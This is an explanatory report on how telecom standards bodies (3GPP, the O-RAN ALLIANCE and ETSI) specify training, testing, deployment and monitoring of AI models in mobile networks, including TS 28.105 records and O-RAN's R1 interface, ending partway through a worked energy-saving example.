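# How telecom standards bodies govern AI models in mobile networks

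## The three standards bodies and the models they deal with

A mobile network is a system of radio stations, computers and software that connects phones to one another and to the internet. Operators, the companies that run these networks, buy most of their equipment and software from other companies, called vendors, and often combine several vendors' products in one network. These products work together because vendors build them to shared technical documents. Since the late 2010s, these documents have also covered machine learning, in which engineers create a model by fitting the numbers inside a program (its weights) to example data instead of writing its rules by hand.

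3GPP, the O-RAN ALLIANCE and ETSI write most of the documents that deal with AI models in mobile networks. None of them is a government body, and most of what they publish concerns message formats and procedures. But a message format can determine whether an operator may order the retraining of a vendor's model, whether a base station can turn off a model inside a phone, and what evidence of bad performance the operator or base station receives.

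### Where the models sit

A phone connects by radio, over the air interface, to a base station, which has antennas and computers that process their signals. The base stations and the software that controls them make up the radio access network (RAN). The core network sits behind the RAN and handles subscribers, sessions and traffic. The operator's staff configure and supervise all of this through a slower-acting management system, called OAM (operations, administration and maintenance) in the specifications.

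Models can be in any of these places, including the phone. In the core network, they are mainly in the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts, one that trains models and one that runs them and passes on the predictions. One recipient of those predictions is the core function that sets the quality of each data session. This function used to apply a setting, check how well the service ran, and adjust the setting, sometimes over several rounds. Under the newer specifications, it can request candidate settings from the NWDAF, each with a prediction of the quality users would experience.

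### Beams, channel reports and empty cells

Problems in the RAN are harder because conditions there change from moment to moment. A 5G base station with many antennas can concentrate its signal into a narrow beam, but it has to find the right beam for each phone. Conventionally, the base station sends test signals on each beam in turn, and the phone measures them. This takes airtime and soon has to be repeated if the phone is moving. A model can instead use measurements of a few beams to predict which of the others would be strongest. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by staff of the operator China Mobile, describes the conventional methods as inaccurate at medium and high speeds without an unreasonable amount of measuring.

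A second use concerns channel state information (CSI), the phone's report on how the radio signal reaches it, which the base station needs to aim its transmission. Phones typically send a report every 40 to 160 milliseconds, according to *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025). If the phone is in a moving car, its channel may change considerably before the next report. More frequent reports would take up capacity that phones need to send their own data.

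AI models can improve CSI reporting in two ways. In CSI prediction, a model in the phone or the base station estimates the state of the channel a short time ahead. In CSI compression, a model in the phone compresses the report into a short coded message, and a second model in the base station reconstructs the original. Compression therefore needs a two-sided model, a pair that must work together even though the phone and the base station usually come from different companies.

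The third use is saving energy. Cells are often empty at night, so an operator can shut down part of the radio equipment if it comes back on before traffic returns. A model trained on past traffic data predicts each cell's load, and the control software acts on the prediction. Li and colleagues report a trial on more than 5,000 China Mobile base stations in which AI functions, including energy saving, significantly reduced energy use. China Mobile ran the trial itself, on an architecture it advocates, so the trial is better evidence that such functions run at scale than of how much energy another operator would save.

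These models are all small. According to Li and colleagues, models for the three uses usually have fewer than ten million weights, and some energy-saving models have fewer than one million. The models' errors mostly have minor effects, such as a weak signal from a wrong beam or a congested cell from a wrong load forecast. The models are awkward to supervise because there are many of them, they run on equipment from many companies, and some of them act quickly.

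### Who writes the documents

3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, began in 1998 to specify third-generation networks and has since specified the fourth and fifth generations. It is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations. 5G PPP's *3GPP*, a guide for newcomers, lists them: ETSI for Europe, ATIS for North America, CCSA for China, TSDSI for India, TTA for Korea, and ARIB and TTC for Japan. A company cannot join 3GPP directly, so it joins one of these partners, as 5G-ACIA's *About 3GPP* explains, and then sends its engineers to 3GPP's meetings.

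Those engineers supply the text. Companies submit proposals to working groups, which debate them, turn them into drafts, and can vote if they fail to agree. The working groups belong to three larger groups: RAN for the radio side, SA for architecture, security and management, and CT for core-network protocols and phones. Each of the three holds a quarterly plenary to approve finished work. The working groups that matter most for AI are RAN1, which deals with the radio signal itself, and SA5, which deals with the management system. More than 590 delegates attended the June 2026 plenaries in Singapore, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21 which will specify 6G RAN, Core* (2026).

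3GPP is not a legal entity, and its documents have no legal standing of their own. They become official when the partners republish them. ETSI changes the number slightly when it republishes a document, so 3GPP's TR 21.900 becomes ETSI TR 121 900.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE is younger and has a narrower purpose. Five operators (AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange) founded it in 2018 to open up the inside of the RAN, where an operator had usually depended on one vendor for everything. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* divides the alliance's output into automation and a set of interfaces between components of a base station. The main one links the radio unit at the antennas to the computers that process its signals, so that an operator can buy the two from different companies.

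For automation, O-RAN specifies two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs), platforms on which an operator can install control software from other suppliers. Programs on the slower controller are called rApps, and programs on the faster one are called xApps. The rApps get data and AI services through an interface called R1. An energy-saving model, for example, could run as an rApp from a company that makes no base stations. In 2025 O-RAN and 3GPP agreed that, for 6G, 3GPP will keep sole responsibility for the air interface and O-RAN will specify the link to the radio unit.

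ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has over 900 members from more than 60 countries and is one of only three bodies that the European Union officially recognises as a European Standards Organisation (ETSI, 2026). Neither 3GPP nor O-RAN has that status. ETSI is one of 3GPP's seven partners, and 3GPP's support office shares its address in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France. ETSI also adopts O-RAN documents as Publicly Available Specifications, a procedure for texts written elsewhere. It adopted O-RAN's specification for the link to the radio unit this way in 2022.

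ETSI lists more than a dozen groups of its own that do some AI work, including Securing AI (SAI), Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI) and Zero-touch Service Management (ZSM). ENI and ZSM deal with networks that largely run themselves. A coordination group has met since 2020 to keep the groups from duplicating one another's work, but it writes no standards. In June 2026 ETSI added a committee called TC NET, whose tasks include frameworks for AI agents that operate networks. The committee's first meeting is scheduled for October 2026.

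### A report requires nothing

All three bodies publish technical specifications (TS), which set requirements, and technical reports (TR), which record studies. An outsider can easily confuse the two because they look alike, carry similar numbers and come from the same groups. Under 3GPP's *Specification drafting rules* (2024), only a specification may contain provisions that a product has to meet before its maker can claim compliance. The word "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Everything in a report is informative, including its annexes.

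3GPP also marks a report's status in its number. Under ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the republished edition of 3GPP's own procedures, a report whose second number is in the 800s is a working paper that the partners are not meant to republish. TR 38.843, the study on which all of 3GPP's air-interface work on AI rests, is one of these. Researchers cite it most readily when they describe how 3GPP manages models over the air, but vendors do not have to follow any of it. Only the material that later working groups carried over into specifications is binding. Similarly, the O-RAN Alliance lists specifications for R1 and other interfaces among the duties of its Working Group 2, but only a technical report for the AI workflow.

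Under 3GPP's drafting rules, every requirement on a product must be testable. In the rules' example, a tester can send a phone a message and check that it answers within a given time, but cannot check that the phone's software has moved into a particular internal state. The rules allow requirements about internal states, because they can be useful and even essential for describing how a system works, but treat only outward behaviour as verifiable. The inside of a trained model is an extreme case of an internal state, so the drafting conventions of telecom specifications favoured rules about a model's surroundings well before anyone had to decide how to govern AI.

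### The bargain over proprietary models

The three bodies decided to standardise interfaces, data and procedures, and to leave a model's algorithm and weights to the company that made it. That decision shapes nearly every rule they have written for AI. In its account of a talk by Juan Montojo, the Qualcomm engineer who led the air-interface work, 3GPP (2025) says there are "no plans in sight to specify AI/ML models themselves". The same account lists what 3GPP specifies instead, including operator control, performance monitoring, activation and deactivation, data collection, model transfer and testing.

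Li and colleagues set the same boundary and explain why. A model is a kind of algorithm, and telecom standards have never specified how vendors should write their algorithms. The one difference is that a vendor can produce a new model from fresh data at any time, whereas a conventional algorithm stays as its programmers left it. The standards have therefore concentrated on what this difference makes necessary, such as identifying which model is running, replacing it, and falling back to a conventional method.

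Commercial secrecy is the other reason. Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje, who wrote for 3GPP's management group SA5 while working at Intel, NEC and Nokia, feared that loading one vendor's model into another vendor's equipment would expose proprietary details and let rivals reconstruct the model. They explain that SA5's remedy was to write its specifications for an "ML entity", which is either the model or a container holding the model and a description of it. The management system can have the entity trained, tested, loaded or deactivated without anybody opening it.

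Rival companies can accept this arrangement, but it means an operator can learn that a model performs badly, and turn it off, without being able to find out why it failed. The arrangement is also somewhat harder to maintain where two companies' models have to work as a pair. Huang and colleagues report that 3GPP, in its Release 19 studies, found it feasible to publish complete reference models for CSI compression, including their parameters, for each vendor to train its own model against. 3GPP would then have standardised a model, though the vendors' products would remain private.

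### The stages of a model's life

The bodies regulate the sequence of steps around the model, which they call life-cycle management (LCM). According to Yao and colleagues, SA5's workflow has four phases.

The first phase is training, which includes validation and testing. The vendor or operator fits the model to data, then validates it by comparing its performance on the training data with its performance on data held back. If the gap is large, they retrain it. They then test the model on separate data and retrain it if it fails. The second phase is emulation, which SA5 made optional. It runs the model in an imitation of the network before the model is used in the real one. The third phase, deployment, loads the model into the function that will use it, and is unnecessary if the same equipment both trains and runs the model. In the last phase, inference, the model makes predictions for the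 live network while the management system monitors its performance and can activate, restrict or deactivate it. Poor results at this stage can start a new round of training.

For models on the air interface, 3GPP has so far assumed offline training, in which a model is fully trained before it enters the commercial network and does not keep learning there. Montojo expected some online training to appear with 6G. Offline training makes supervision simpler, since the model tested is the same one in use. But the model cannot adapt, so its performance declines as conditions diverge from its training data, a problem engineers call drift.

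### A slow track and a fast track

3GPP has divided the supervision of models between two lines of work, which Huang and colleagues call related but distinct. SA5 is responsible for the slower line, which runs through the management system and covers training, validation, testing, loading and retraining. Its central document is TS 28.105. The RAN groups are responsible for the faster line, which runs over the air interface. It covers the urgent questions of whether a model suits current conditions, how well it is currently performing, and whether to switch to another model or to fallback, the conventional method without AI.

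A phone's beam predictions may go wrong when its owner walks from a street into a station hall. The base station has to react at once, and can return to ordinary beam measurement. If the same model keeps failing in many such places, the fast side can report the pattern to the management system, which can have the model retrained or replaced. This division of work is partly Huang and colleagues' own proposal. TR 38.843 describes a single management function and doesn't specify where it is located or how fast it operates. The NWDAF fits neither track. It developed separately in the core network, under its own specification.

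### From Release 15 to 6G

3GPP publishes its specifications in dated packages called releases. It specifies each feature in three stages: what the service should do (stage 1), which parts of the network do it and what they exchange (stage 2), and the exact protocols (stage 3). 3GPP then freezes the release, after which nobody may add functions to it. Corrections continue for at least two years, and 3GPP's *Releases* warns that management and test specifications may lag well behind. A requirement on a model can therefore be in force for some time before there is an agreed test for it.

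| Release | Functions frozen | Main AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2019 | NWDAF enters the core network |
| 16 | July 2020 | NWDAF gets its own specification, TS 23.288 |
| 17 | March 2022 | NWDAF gains a model-training function; TS 28.105 opens the slow track |
| 18 | March 2024 | TS 28.105 grows to cover later phases; TR 38.843 opens the fast track with a study |
| 19 | September 2025 | First air-interface specifications for AI: beam management, CSI prediction, positioning |
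| 20 | March 2027 (planned) | Two-sided CSI compression; studies for 6G |
| 21 | December 2028 (planned) | First 6G specifications |

Some accounts, including Taksande and colleagues', date 3GPP's machine-learning work from Release 17. The starting date depends on what counts as machine-learning work. The NWDAF existed two releases earlier as a source of network analytics, but 3GPP only gave it a distinct function for training models in Release 17.

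Release 20 covers both 5G and 6G. Jain and Chen (2026), in *3GPP Release 20*, describe a 5G part that contains studies and specifications and a 6G part that contains only studies, so the start of 6G specification is hard to date exactly. GSMA's *6G Progress Report* dates it to March 2026, when a plenary in Fukuoka approved the first 6G work item, and 6GWorld's *3GPP in Fukuoka* notes that a draft of the 6G requirements, TS 22.270, was already visible by then. Ericsson dates it to March 2027, when Release 21 starts in its timeline, and expects finished specifications early in 2029 and commercial networks in 2030.

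Montojo said that AI would be in Release 21 from the first day, but its place there is still unsettled. In October 2026, Tomás (2026) reported in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that 3GPP was weighing three designs for the core network: AI inside the existing functions, a separate AI domain, or an architecture built around agents. The same month, 3GPP postponed until December a more basic decision about how 6G will replace 5G, on which the European manufacturers and Huawei disagreed, Muñoz (2026) reported in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo sobre cómo sustituirá*.

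## Collecting data, training and testing a model

An operator that wants a model trained sends an order to the training software, which is usually a vendor's product. 3GPP specified the order, the progress messages and the final report in TS 28.105, the central document of the slow track. ETSI published the Release 19 edition as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). In TS 28.105, the training software is a "producer" and whoever places the order is a "consumer", which can be the operator's staff, the management system or another network function.

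The two sides communicate through shared records, which 3GPP calls objects. Each record has named fields, and the consumer can read all of them and change some. The operator orders training by creating an `MLTrainingRequest` record and cancels the order by setting one of that record's fields to TRUE. `MLTrainingProcess` holds the progress, `MLTrainingReport` holds the result, and `MLModel` represents the model.

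Earlier editions called the model's record an "ML entity". 3GPP changed the name in September 2024, but the record is still a "manageable representation" of an algorithm, and the specification still does not cover the algorithm itself.

### Ordering the training

Suppose an operator uses a load-forecasting model to save energy at night. A concert hall has opened in one district, and the forecasts there are now too low on concert nights. The operator therefore requests retraining. The table shows the main fields of the request, with invented entries.

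| Field | What it holds | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| `mLTrainingType` | The kind of training | Retraining |
| `mLModelRef` | The model to train | Load forecaster, version 3 |
| `trainingRequestSource` | Who is asking | The operator's energy team |
| `expectedRuntimeContext` | Where the model will run, and what supplies its data | 40 base stations in the district |
| `performanceRequirements` | An output, a metric and a score | Forecast load, "accuracy", 90% |
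| `candidateTrainingDataSource` (optional) | Addresses of data the operator offers | Eight weekly files of traffic counts |
| `trainingDataQualityScore` (optional) | A rating of that data from 0 to 100 | 85 |

A compliant training product must support every field here that is not marked optional. The operator can order initial training, for a model that does not exist yet, or retraining, which produces a new version of a model with the same kinds of input and output but usually different weights. Release 19 added pre-specialised training, which uses data that is not specific to one task, and fine-tuning, which narrows a pre-specialised model to a single task.

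3GPP defines the score as a percentage but leaves the name of the metric as free text, and the specification doesn't define "accuracy" for a load forecast. One vendor could count a forecast as accurate if it came within 5% of the real load, and another if it came within 20%. The suggested metrics also include mean squared error, which is not a percentage. An operator therefore has to define the metric in the contract for a score of 90% to be meaningful.

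The field for operating conditions cannot express all the conditions it is meant to describe. ETSI's text gives the example of a consumer that needs a model for a business district where users move at no more than 30 km/h. But the field can hold only the names of the equipment that will run the model and the equipment that will supply its data. The operator can specify "city centre" only by listing the base stations there.

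### Choosing and checking the data

The training software can use most of the data that the management system already collects: performance counters, alarms, configuration records, users' quality-of-experience reports, predictions from the NWDAF, and traces that include measurements made by phones. It may use all, some or none of the data the operator offered, and it may add other data. Each vendor has its own format for training data, so an operator with two vendors may have to prepare the same traffic counts twice.

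Some of this data will be imprecise, missing or late. Cleaning it all before training does not fully solve the problem, because a model trained only on clean data can come to depend on a few precise inputs. When one of those inputs fails in the live network, the model makes large errors even though other sources still hold the information it needs. 3GPP therefore recommends that the training software check its input for errors and that the consumer be told of any errors in the data used for training. The quality score in the request serves the same purpose, and a score of 0 marks data as unusable.

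Release 19 also lets the operator ask for evenly distributed data, such as equal numbers of samples from each area, and state a preference about outliers, the values at the extremes of the range. In the example, concert nights are outliers, but they are also the nights the operator most wants the model to learn. The field for this preference, `trainingDataWithOrWithoutOutliers`, can be TRUE or FALSE. Its definition doesn't say which setting keeps outliers and which disregards them, so two vendors could read the same setting in opposite ways.

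### Following, pausing and cancelling the process

The training software accepts or rejects the order. If it accepts, it schedules the training and then creates an `MLTrainingProcess` record. While the process is running, the record shows whether it is collecting data, preparing the data, or training. The record also holds the conditions for stopping the training and a priority from 0 to 65,535, where a lower number means more urgent.

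3GPP kept the training process separate from the training request because they need not match one to one. Several network functions may request retraining of the same model, and a single process can handle all of these requests. The operator can pause that process when computing power is short, even though the operator made none of the requests.

The operator pauses or cancels the process by setting `suspendProcess` or `cancelProcess` to TRUE. The list of requirements makes control over the process mandatory, including suspending and resuming it, but the list of fields marks both switches as optional. If a vendor left them out and an operator complained, each could cite one of the lists in support.

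### Reading the training report

In the example, the training finishes overnight and the operator receives an `MLTrainingReport`. The figures are again invented.

| Field | Support | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| `modelPerformanceTraining` | Mandatory | 94% |
| `areNewTrainingDataUsed` | Mandatory | TRUE |
| `mLModelGeneratedRef` | Mandatory | Load forecaster, version 4 |
| `usedConsumerTrainingData` | Conditional | Six of the operator's eight files |
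| `modelPerformanceValidation` | Optional | 83% |
| `modelConfidenceIndication` | Optional | 88% |

Version 4 has met the operator's 90% target, because `performanceRequirements` is defined as the performance expected "when performing on the training data", and the model scored 94% on that data. The validation score is a better guide, because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it. Suppose the vendor trained the model on 800 forecasts and held back 200 for validation. The model got 752 of the 800 right (94%), but only 166 of the 200 (83%).

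3GPP knew of the problem, and ETSI's text describes the training software repeating its work until both the training and validation scores are good enough. But the standard only recommends reporting the validation score, and the field for it is optional. A vendor could therefore comply while giving the operator the 94% training score and omitting the 83% validation score.

The report also lacks a field for the number of samples. A score of 83% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way if it comes from 200 held-back forecasts, and about sixteen if it comes from 20. 3GPP defined a field for the ratio of validation data to all the data and wrote that the consumer needs it to have confidence in the scores, but it is missing from the report's list of fields.

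A single accuracy figure also combines different kinds of error. A load forecast that is too high wastes some electricity, while one that is too low leaves equipment off when it is needed, such as when thousands of people leave a concert. The operator can request a separate score for each kind of error only if the vendor's product supports a metric that distinguishes them.

### Testing and trial runs

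The vendor uses validation to choose between versions of a model during training, so a good validation score may partly reflect that choice. Testing on separate data avoids this bias. The operator creates an `MLTestingRequest` that names the model, and receives an `MLTestingReport` with a score and the address of the detailed results. These results contain the model's output for each test example, so they can be more informative than anything in the training report, but the vendor again chooses their format.

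The testing software collects and selects the test data. The request has no field for the operator to supply its own data or set a pass mark, although the requirements state that the operator must be able to set a testing policy. The software that trained the model may also test it. In the example, the vendor could report a test score of 92% on data from ordinary weeknights, and the operator could not tell from the score whether the model can handle a concert. To find out, the operator would have to match the detailed results to dates or run its own trial.

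3GPP provided for trying out a model in an imitation of the network, a process it calls inference emulation. An `AIMLInferenceEmulationReport` contains the results. Emulation can reveal problems that tests on stored data cannot. For example, if the model shuts down one cell, phones move to neighbouring cells and increase the load there, and an emulator can reproduce these effects. Release 19 added a recommendation that the operator be able to choose between several emulated environments and set the scope and duration of the run.

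3GPP made emulation optional and standardized the form of its reports, but left the way to start an emulation outside the specification. For an operator with several vendors, this makes emulation the least usable step in the sequence, although it comes closest to showing what a model will do in the network.

### What triggers retraining

The operator in the example noticed the bad forecasts itself, but software can also monitor the model. A training product must let the operator set thresholds on performance measurements, and a `ThresholdMonitor` record holds them. The software may retrain a model without an order if the model's performance falls below a threshold, if new data describing a change in the network becomes available, or if the model fails validation, testing or emulation. The software then reports the new version to every consumer that has subscribed to the results.

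Thresholds can detect drift only in what the operator chose to measure. Poor accuracy on a few concert nights, for example, might never trigger a threshold on average monthly accuracy.

### What the operator cannot see

After these steps, the operator knows that version 4 exists, how it scored on data the vendor chose, and which of the operator's files the vendor used. The model's record also names the equipment or systems that supplied training data. The vendor can withhold the data it added, the test set, the algorithm and the weights. If training fails, the vendor can write whatever it likes in the field for the reason, because the field's content isn't standardized.

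The operator therefore cannot tell from the records why version 4 still underestimates the peak during a concert. The vendor may have discarded concert nights as outliers, had too few of them, or used a type of model that predicts sudden peaks poorly. Each cause has a different remedy, so the operator has to ask the vendor which cause applies. Release 19 added an optional field for explaining individual predictions, one of several trust indicators that belong to a later stage.

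### What each release added

The Release 17 edition dealt mainly with training. It covered training requests, processes and reports, and the handling of errors in data. Release 18 extended the same approach to testing, emulation, deployment and live use. Release 19 added new ways of training, nearly all through a single change request that 3GPP approved in September 2025, the month the release froze. The text shows some signs of haste. For example, one definition still marks a point as "FFS" (for further study).

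Federated learning is the most important addition for operators whose data is spread over regions or companies. One training function acts as a server and several others as clients. The server sends the current model to each client. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so the data samples never leave the client. The server combines these changes into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough.

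The operator can set conditions for clients to take part, such as a minimum number of data samples and a minimum time they must be available. It should also be able to see how the final model performs on each client's data, because a shared model can do well on average but badly in one region. However, this per-client score is an optional field in the report.

Distributed training divides one large job among several training functions, either to save time or because the job does not fit on one machine. The operator can state the expected training time in minutes, suggest which machines to use, and ask that the data not be split. The method of dividing the work remains proprietary.

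Release 19 also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. On a live network, a bad trial can degrade service for users. 3GPP recommended that operators be able to limit the area where trials take place, the range of settings the software may try, and how far performance may fall. If the software behaves unexpectedly, it should be able to return to a conventional method, go back one step or stop. Release 19 does not yet support this kind of live training, only offline reinforcement learning from records collected beforehand.

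The requirements for all of these methods use the word "should", so a vendor can comply with the Release 19 edition without offering any of them. An operator that wants federated learning has to require it in the purchase contract.

### Training and prediction in the NWDAF

The core network has its own specification for training models, TS 23.288. 3GPP (2025) reproduced the main definitions in TR 22.850, a draft study of how its groups use AI terms. Within the NWDAF, the model training logical function (MTLF) trains models and the analytics logical function (AnLF) makes predictions. An operator can place the two in different NWDAFs, for example with one central MTLF and several AnLFs near the users. The AnLF subscribes to the MTLF's model service, and the MTLF notifies it when a model is available.

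TS 23.288 handles scores better than TS 28.105 does. Its accuracy information gives the number of correct predictions out of all predictions and the number of samples, so the recipient can tell a score based on 20 cases from one based on 20,000.

Acting on a model's prediction can make the prediction look wrong. If the NWDAF predicts congestion and another function moves traffic away, the congestion may never happen. Retraining the model without accounting for this would teach it to stop predicting congestion. Under TS 23.288, the function that used the prediction can send feedback that it took action, so the trainer knows that later measurements may not be a fair test.

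Because the trainer and predictor are separate, one vendor's predictor could use a model from another vendor's trainer. In TS 23.288, an interoperability indicator lists the vendors allowed to retrieve models from a given trainer. The indicator covers only permission, so the two companies have to make sure between themselves that the predictor's software can run the model.

In the management system, 3GPP started from the opposite assumption, that models are "not expected to be multi-vendor objects", in the words of ETSI's edition of TS 28.105. One vendor's software therefore passes on what its model has learned instead of the model itself. This "ML knowledge" can be a table of inputs and recommended outputs, a statistic or a regression. For example, knowledge from a model that manages handovers between cells by day could help train another for the night. The contents have no standard form,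 and only parties with a prior agreement can use them. Vendors have reason to be careful about such agreements, since a large enough table of inputs and outputs would let a rival train an imitation of the model.

### The dispute over data from phones

Models inside phones need training data from phones, and none of the arrangements described so far were designed to provide it. 3GPP noted in TR 22.850 that the Release 18 work on TS 28.105 did not cover models in phones or two-sided models. A phone's chipmaker usually trains the phone's model on its own servers and needs radio measurements from many places and networks.

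3GPP's radio groups have discussed three routes for these measurements. The phone could send them straight to the chip maker's server as ordinary internet traffic, through the operator's core network, or through the operator's management system. The dispute arises because the routes differ in who can see and control the data.

The direct route suits the chip maker, which can collect what it likes in its own format without showing competitors or operators the data it trains its models on. The operator, however, would carry the traffic without knowing what it contained, even though the measurements come from its network and can reveal where its subscribers are. Either of the other routes would let the operator inspect the data, limit when phones send it and check that subscribers have agreed. It would also give the operator a say in whether a chip maker gets any data.

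Every way of collecting data has drawbacks for network vendors. A phone can measure beams only if the base station transmits them, so collecting data for the chip maker takes up the base station's airtime. Detailed measurements of many beams could also reveal how a vendor designed its antennas. But network vendors need measurements from phones to train the models in their own base stations, so they have an interest in some form of standardized collection.

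The Release 19 version of TS 28.105 does not settle whether the management system should carry the training data. It allows training in the management system, the core network and the base station, but does not mention the phone. *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), a set of slides from the management group SA5, lists two studies for Release 20. One is on whether and how to collect training data for models in phones and in the network, and the other is on delivering models to phones through the management system. In July 2025, when the first air-interface specifications for AI were nearly finished, both studies were still plans that depended on progress in 3GPP's radio and architecture groups.

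### The same words in different groups

By Release 19, most of 3GPP's working groups had some AI work, and each had developed its own terms. TR 22.850 began in September 2024 as an attempt to compare them. The December 2025 draft contains several differences that would matter to an operator:

| Term | SA5 (management) | RAN1 (radio signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A separate stage after training | A part of training |
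| Renewing a model | "Retraining", which leaves its structure alone | "Update", which may change its structure |
| Activation | Switches on the function that makes predictions | Switches on one model for one feature |

Two suppliers could both tell an operator that they have tested a model and mean different things by "tested". 3GPP nevertheless found no critical inconsistencies and attributed most of the differences to the groups' different jobs, which is a fair conclusion about the terminology. But the study also found that three groups had each specified services for training models, and that three had each specified services for collecting data. It did not analyse in detail whether these services overlap or conflict. Two sets of procedures for the same task would burden operators more than two definitions of "testing".

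The outcome is a list of common definitions, which 3GPP intends to add to its general vocabulary, TR 21.905. One of them defines an ML model as a mathematical algorithm. SA5 had instead defined it as a representation of an algorithm, so that the algorithm itself could stay out of the specification. SA5 can keep its definition, because TS 28.105 gives its own definitions precedence over those in TR 21.905. For the same reason, the common vocabulary will have little effect unless each group edits its own specifications to match.

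## Deploying models and control software from several suppliers

3GPP wrote TS 28.105 assuming that a model would stay with the vendor that trained it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, by contrast, set out to let operators buy control software, and the models inside it, from a company that made none of their base stations.

Base stations could adjust themselves before O-RAN existed. The operator set a target, such as an even load across cells, and the vendor's software inside the base station decided how to reach it. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that O-RAN lets the operator choose the algorithm as well as the target. This works only if the base station gives the algorithm access to the measurements and settings it needs. If the base-station vendor offers few of them, another company's software can control little, even if the controller is open.

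### Two controllers and their interfaces

O-RAN divides control by how quickly a decision is needed. The slower controller, officially the Non-Real-Time RIC, is part of the operator's management software. Its applications, called rApps, can analyze past measurements from many cells and revise a plan over seconds or longer. The faster controller, the Near-Real-Time RIC, runs applications called xApps, which use recent measurements of cells and phones and typically act within 10 milliseconds to one second. The base station keeps the fastest decisions, such as which phone to serve in the next time slot, because a round trip to an outside controller could take longer than the slot.

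Four interfaces do most of the work. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Interface | What it connects | What it carries | Example from energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | rApps and the slower controller's platform | Data, AI services, requests to change settings | Last month's traffic in each cell |
| A1 | The slower and faster controllers | Policies, extra information, model management | "Keep at least 16 of the 64 antenna channels on" |
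| E2 | The faster controller and the base station | Recent measurements and control requests | "Use 32 channels now" |
| O1 | The management software and the base station | Performance figures, alarms, configuration | Energy used and users' speeds overnight |

An A1 policy sets goals or limits, and the xApp decides how to act within them. An rApp can create only the types of policy that the faster controller supports, so it has to look up those types first.

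Some researchers want outside software to make the sub-10-millisecond decisions too. In 2022 they proposed "dApps", which would run inside the base station. In 2026 O-RAN's research group reported on E3, a possible interface for dApps. O-RAN has not yet turned this work into a specification.

### The AI services on R1

O-RAN designed R1 to work the same way whichever company built the platform behind it. O-RAN published the first version in November 2021 and added AI procedures in November 2023, according to the change history in ETSI's *O-RAN R1 interface General Aspects and Principles* (2026). A companion document, ETSI's *O-RAN R1 interface Use Cases and Requirements* (2026), lists what the AI services must support.

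| Step | What an rApp can do | Status in the list of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Add a model to the platform's catalogue, update its entry or remove it | Required |
| Discover | Search the catalogue | Required |
| Store | Save or delete a model, or a record of its location | Not listed, although O-RAN defined the procedure |
| Train | Request training and follow its progress | Required |
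| Offer training | Advertise that it can train models for others | Recommended |
| Deploy | Ask the platform to load a model at a given location | Required |
| Run | Request predictions or cancel the request | Required |
| Report performance | Send performance figures to subscribers | Required |

To register a model, an rApp sends the platform the model's identifier, a description, its input and output data types, and a list of the performance figures that will be available. The platform checks that the rApp has permission and adds the model to the catalogue. R1 requires the model to have been certified and installed beforehand, but does not define the certification.

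The identifier consists of a name, a model version and an artifact version. The developer sets the name and the model version, and a new model version comes only in a new package from the developer. Retraining changes only the artifact version. If the operator from the earlier example retrained version 3 of its load forecaster, the catalogue would still show version 3, with a new artifact version. The operator can therefore distinguish a retrained model from one that its developer has upgraded.

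Other rApps can then discover the model, but only if they have permission to use it. To have a model trained, an rApp sends a request to the platform or to another rApp that offers training. It receives a job number, which it can use to check progress or cancel the job. This allows one company to develop a model, a second to train it and a third to use it.

Deployment is less fully standardised. The rApp that uses the model specifies which model to deploy and where it should run. The platform checks permission, starts the deployment and later reports the outcome. The deployment procedure itself is "not specified in the present document", according to ETSI's text. R1 standardises the request and the response, and the platform vendor decides how to carry out the deployment.

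The rApp that uses a model also reports how well the model performs. The platform or another rApp can subscribe to regular reports, or to a report only when performance falls below a threshold. The supplier of an application therefore provides the evidence about its own product, and whoever registered the model chooses the figures. The O1 measurements give an operator a partly independent check, since they come from the base station and not from the application.

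The requirements document presents each procedure as a table of steps, with a row for exceptions. For registration, training, deployment and performance reports, that row contains only "n/a". The platform can report that a request has failed, but the tables do not describe what either side should do next.

O-RAN's AI/ML workflow report, first published in 2019, covers more than R1 does. It describes ways to divide the work, such as training a model in the slower controller and running it in the faster one, and advises against deploying an untrained model in a live network. Because it is only a technical report, a vendor can comply with R1 without following the report's advice.

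Tests for the AI services are recent. O-RAN Alliance's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) describes a new edition of the R1 test specification with test cases for training, deploying and discovering models. It lists none for performance reporting, which an operator would depend on to notice a failing model. The same announcement gives version 13 of the R1 principles and version 12 of the requirements as current, but in the same month ETSI published version 11 of the principles and version 10 of the requirements. An operator has to name the version in its contracts, because two suppliers could otherwise both comply with R1 while following different versions.

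### One application, from installation to the cell

Suppose the operator buys an energy-saving rApp from a software company. The rApp reduces the number of antenna channels in use at base stations with large antenna arrays, which use a lot of power even late at night. Chih-Lin I and colleagues also use this method as their example. The figures below are invented.

1. The software company delivers a package containing the rApp and a trained model, and the operator installs it on the slower controller. O-RAN released its first specification for the format of such packages in the winter of 2025–26.
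2. The rApp registers with the platform, giving its name, vendor, software version and security credentials. The platform authenticates it and assigns it a number. The rApp then registers its model.
3. The rApp subscribes to traffic and performance data for 40 base stations. From this data the model predicts that one cell will carry 5% of its maximum load at 2 a.m., and that 16 of its 64 channels will be enough.
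4. The rApp asks the platform to create an A1 policy for that cell: use as few channels as possible, but never fewer than 16, and keep users' speeds above a set minimum. The platform checks that the faster controller supports this type of policy and passes it on.
5. An xApp on the faster controller reads the current measurements over E2. At 1 a.m. it finds more traffic than the model predicted, so it asks the base station for 32 channels. An hour later it asks for 16.
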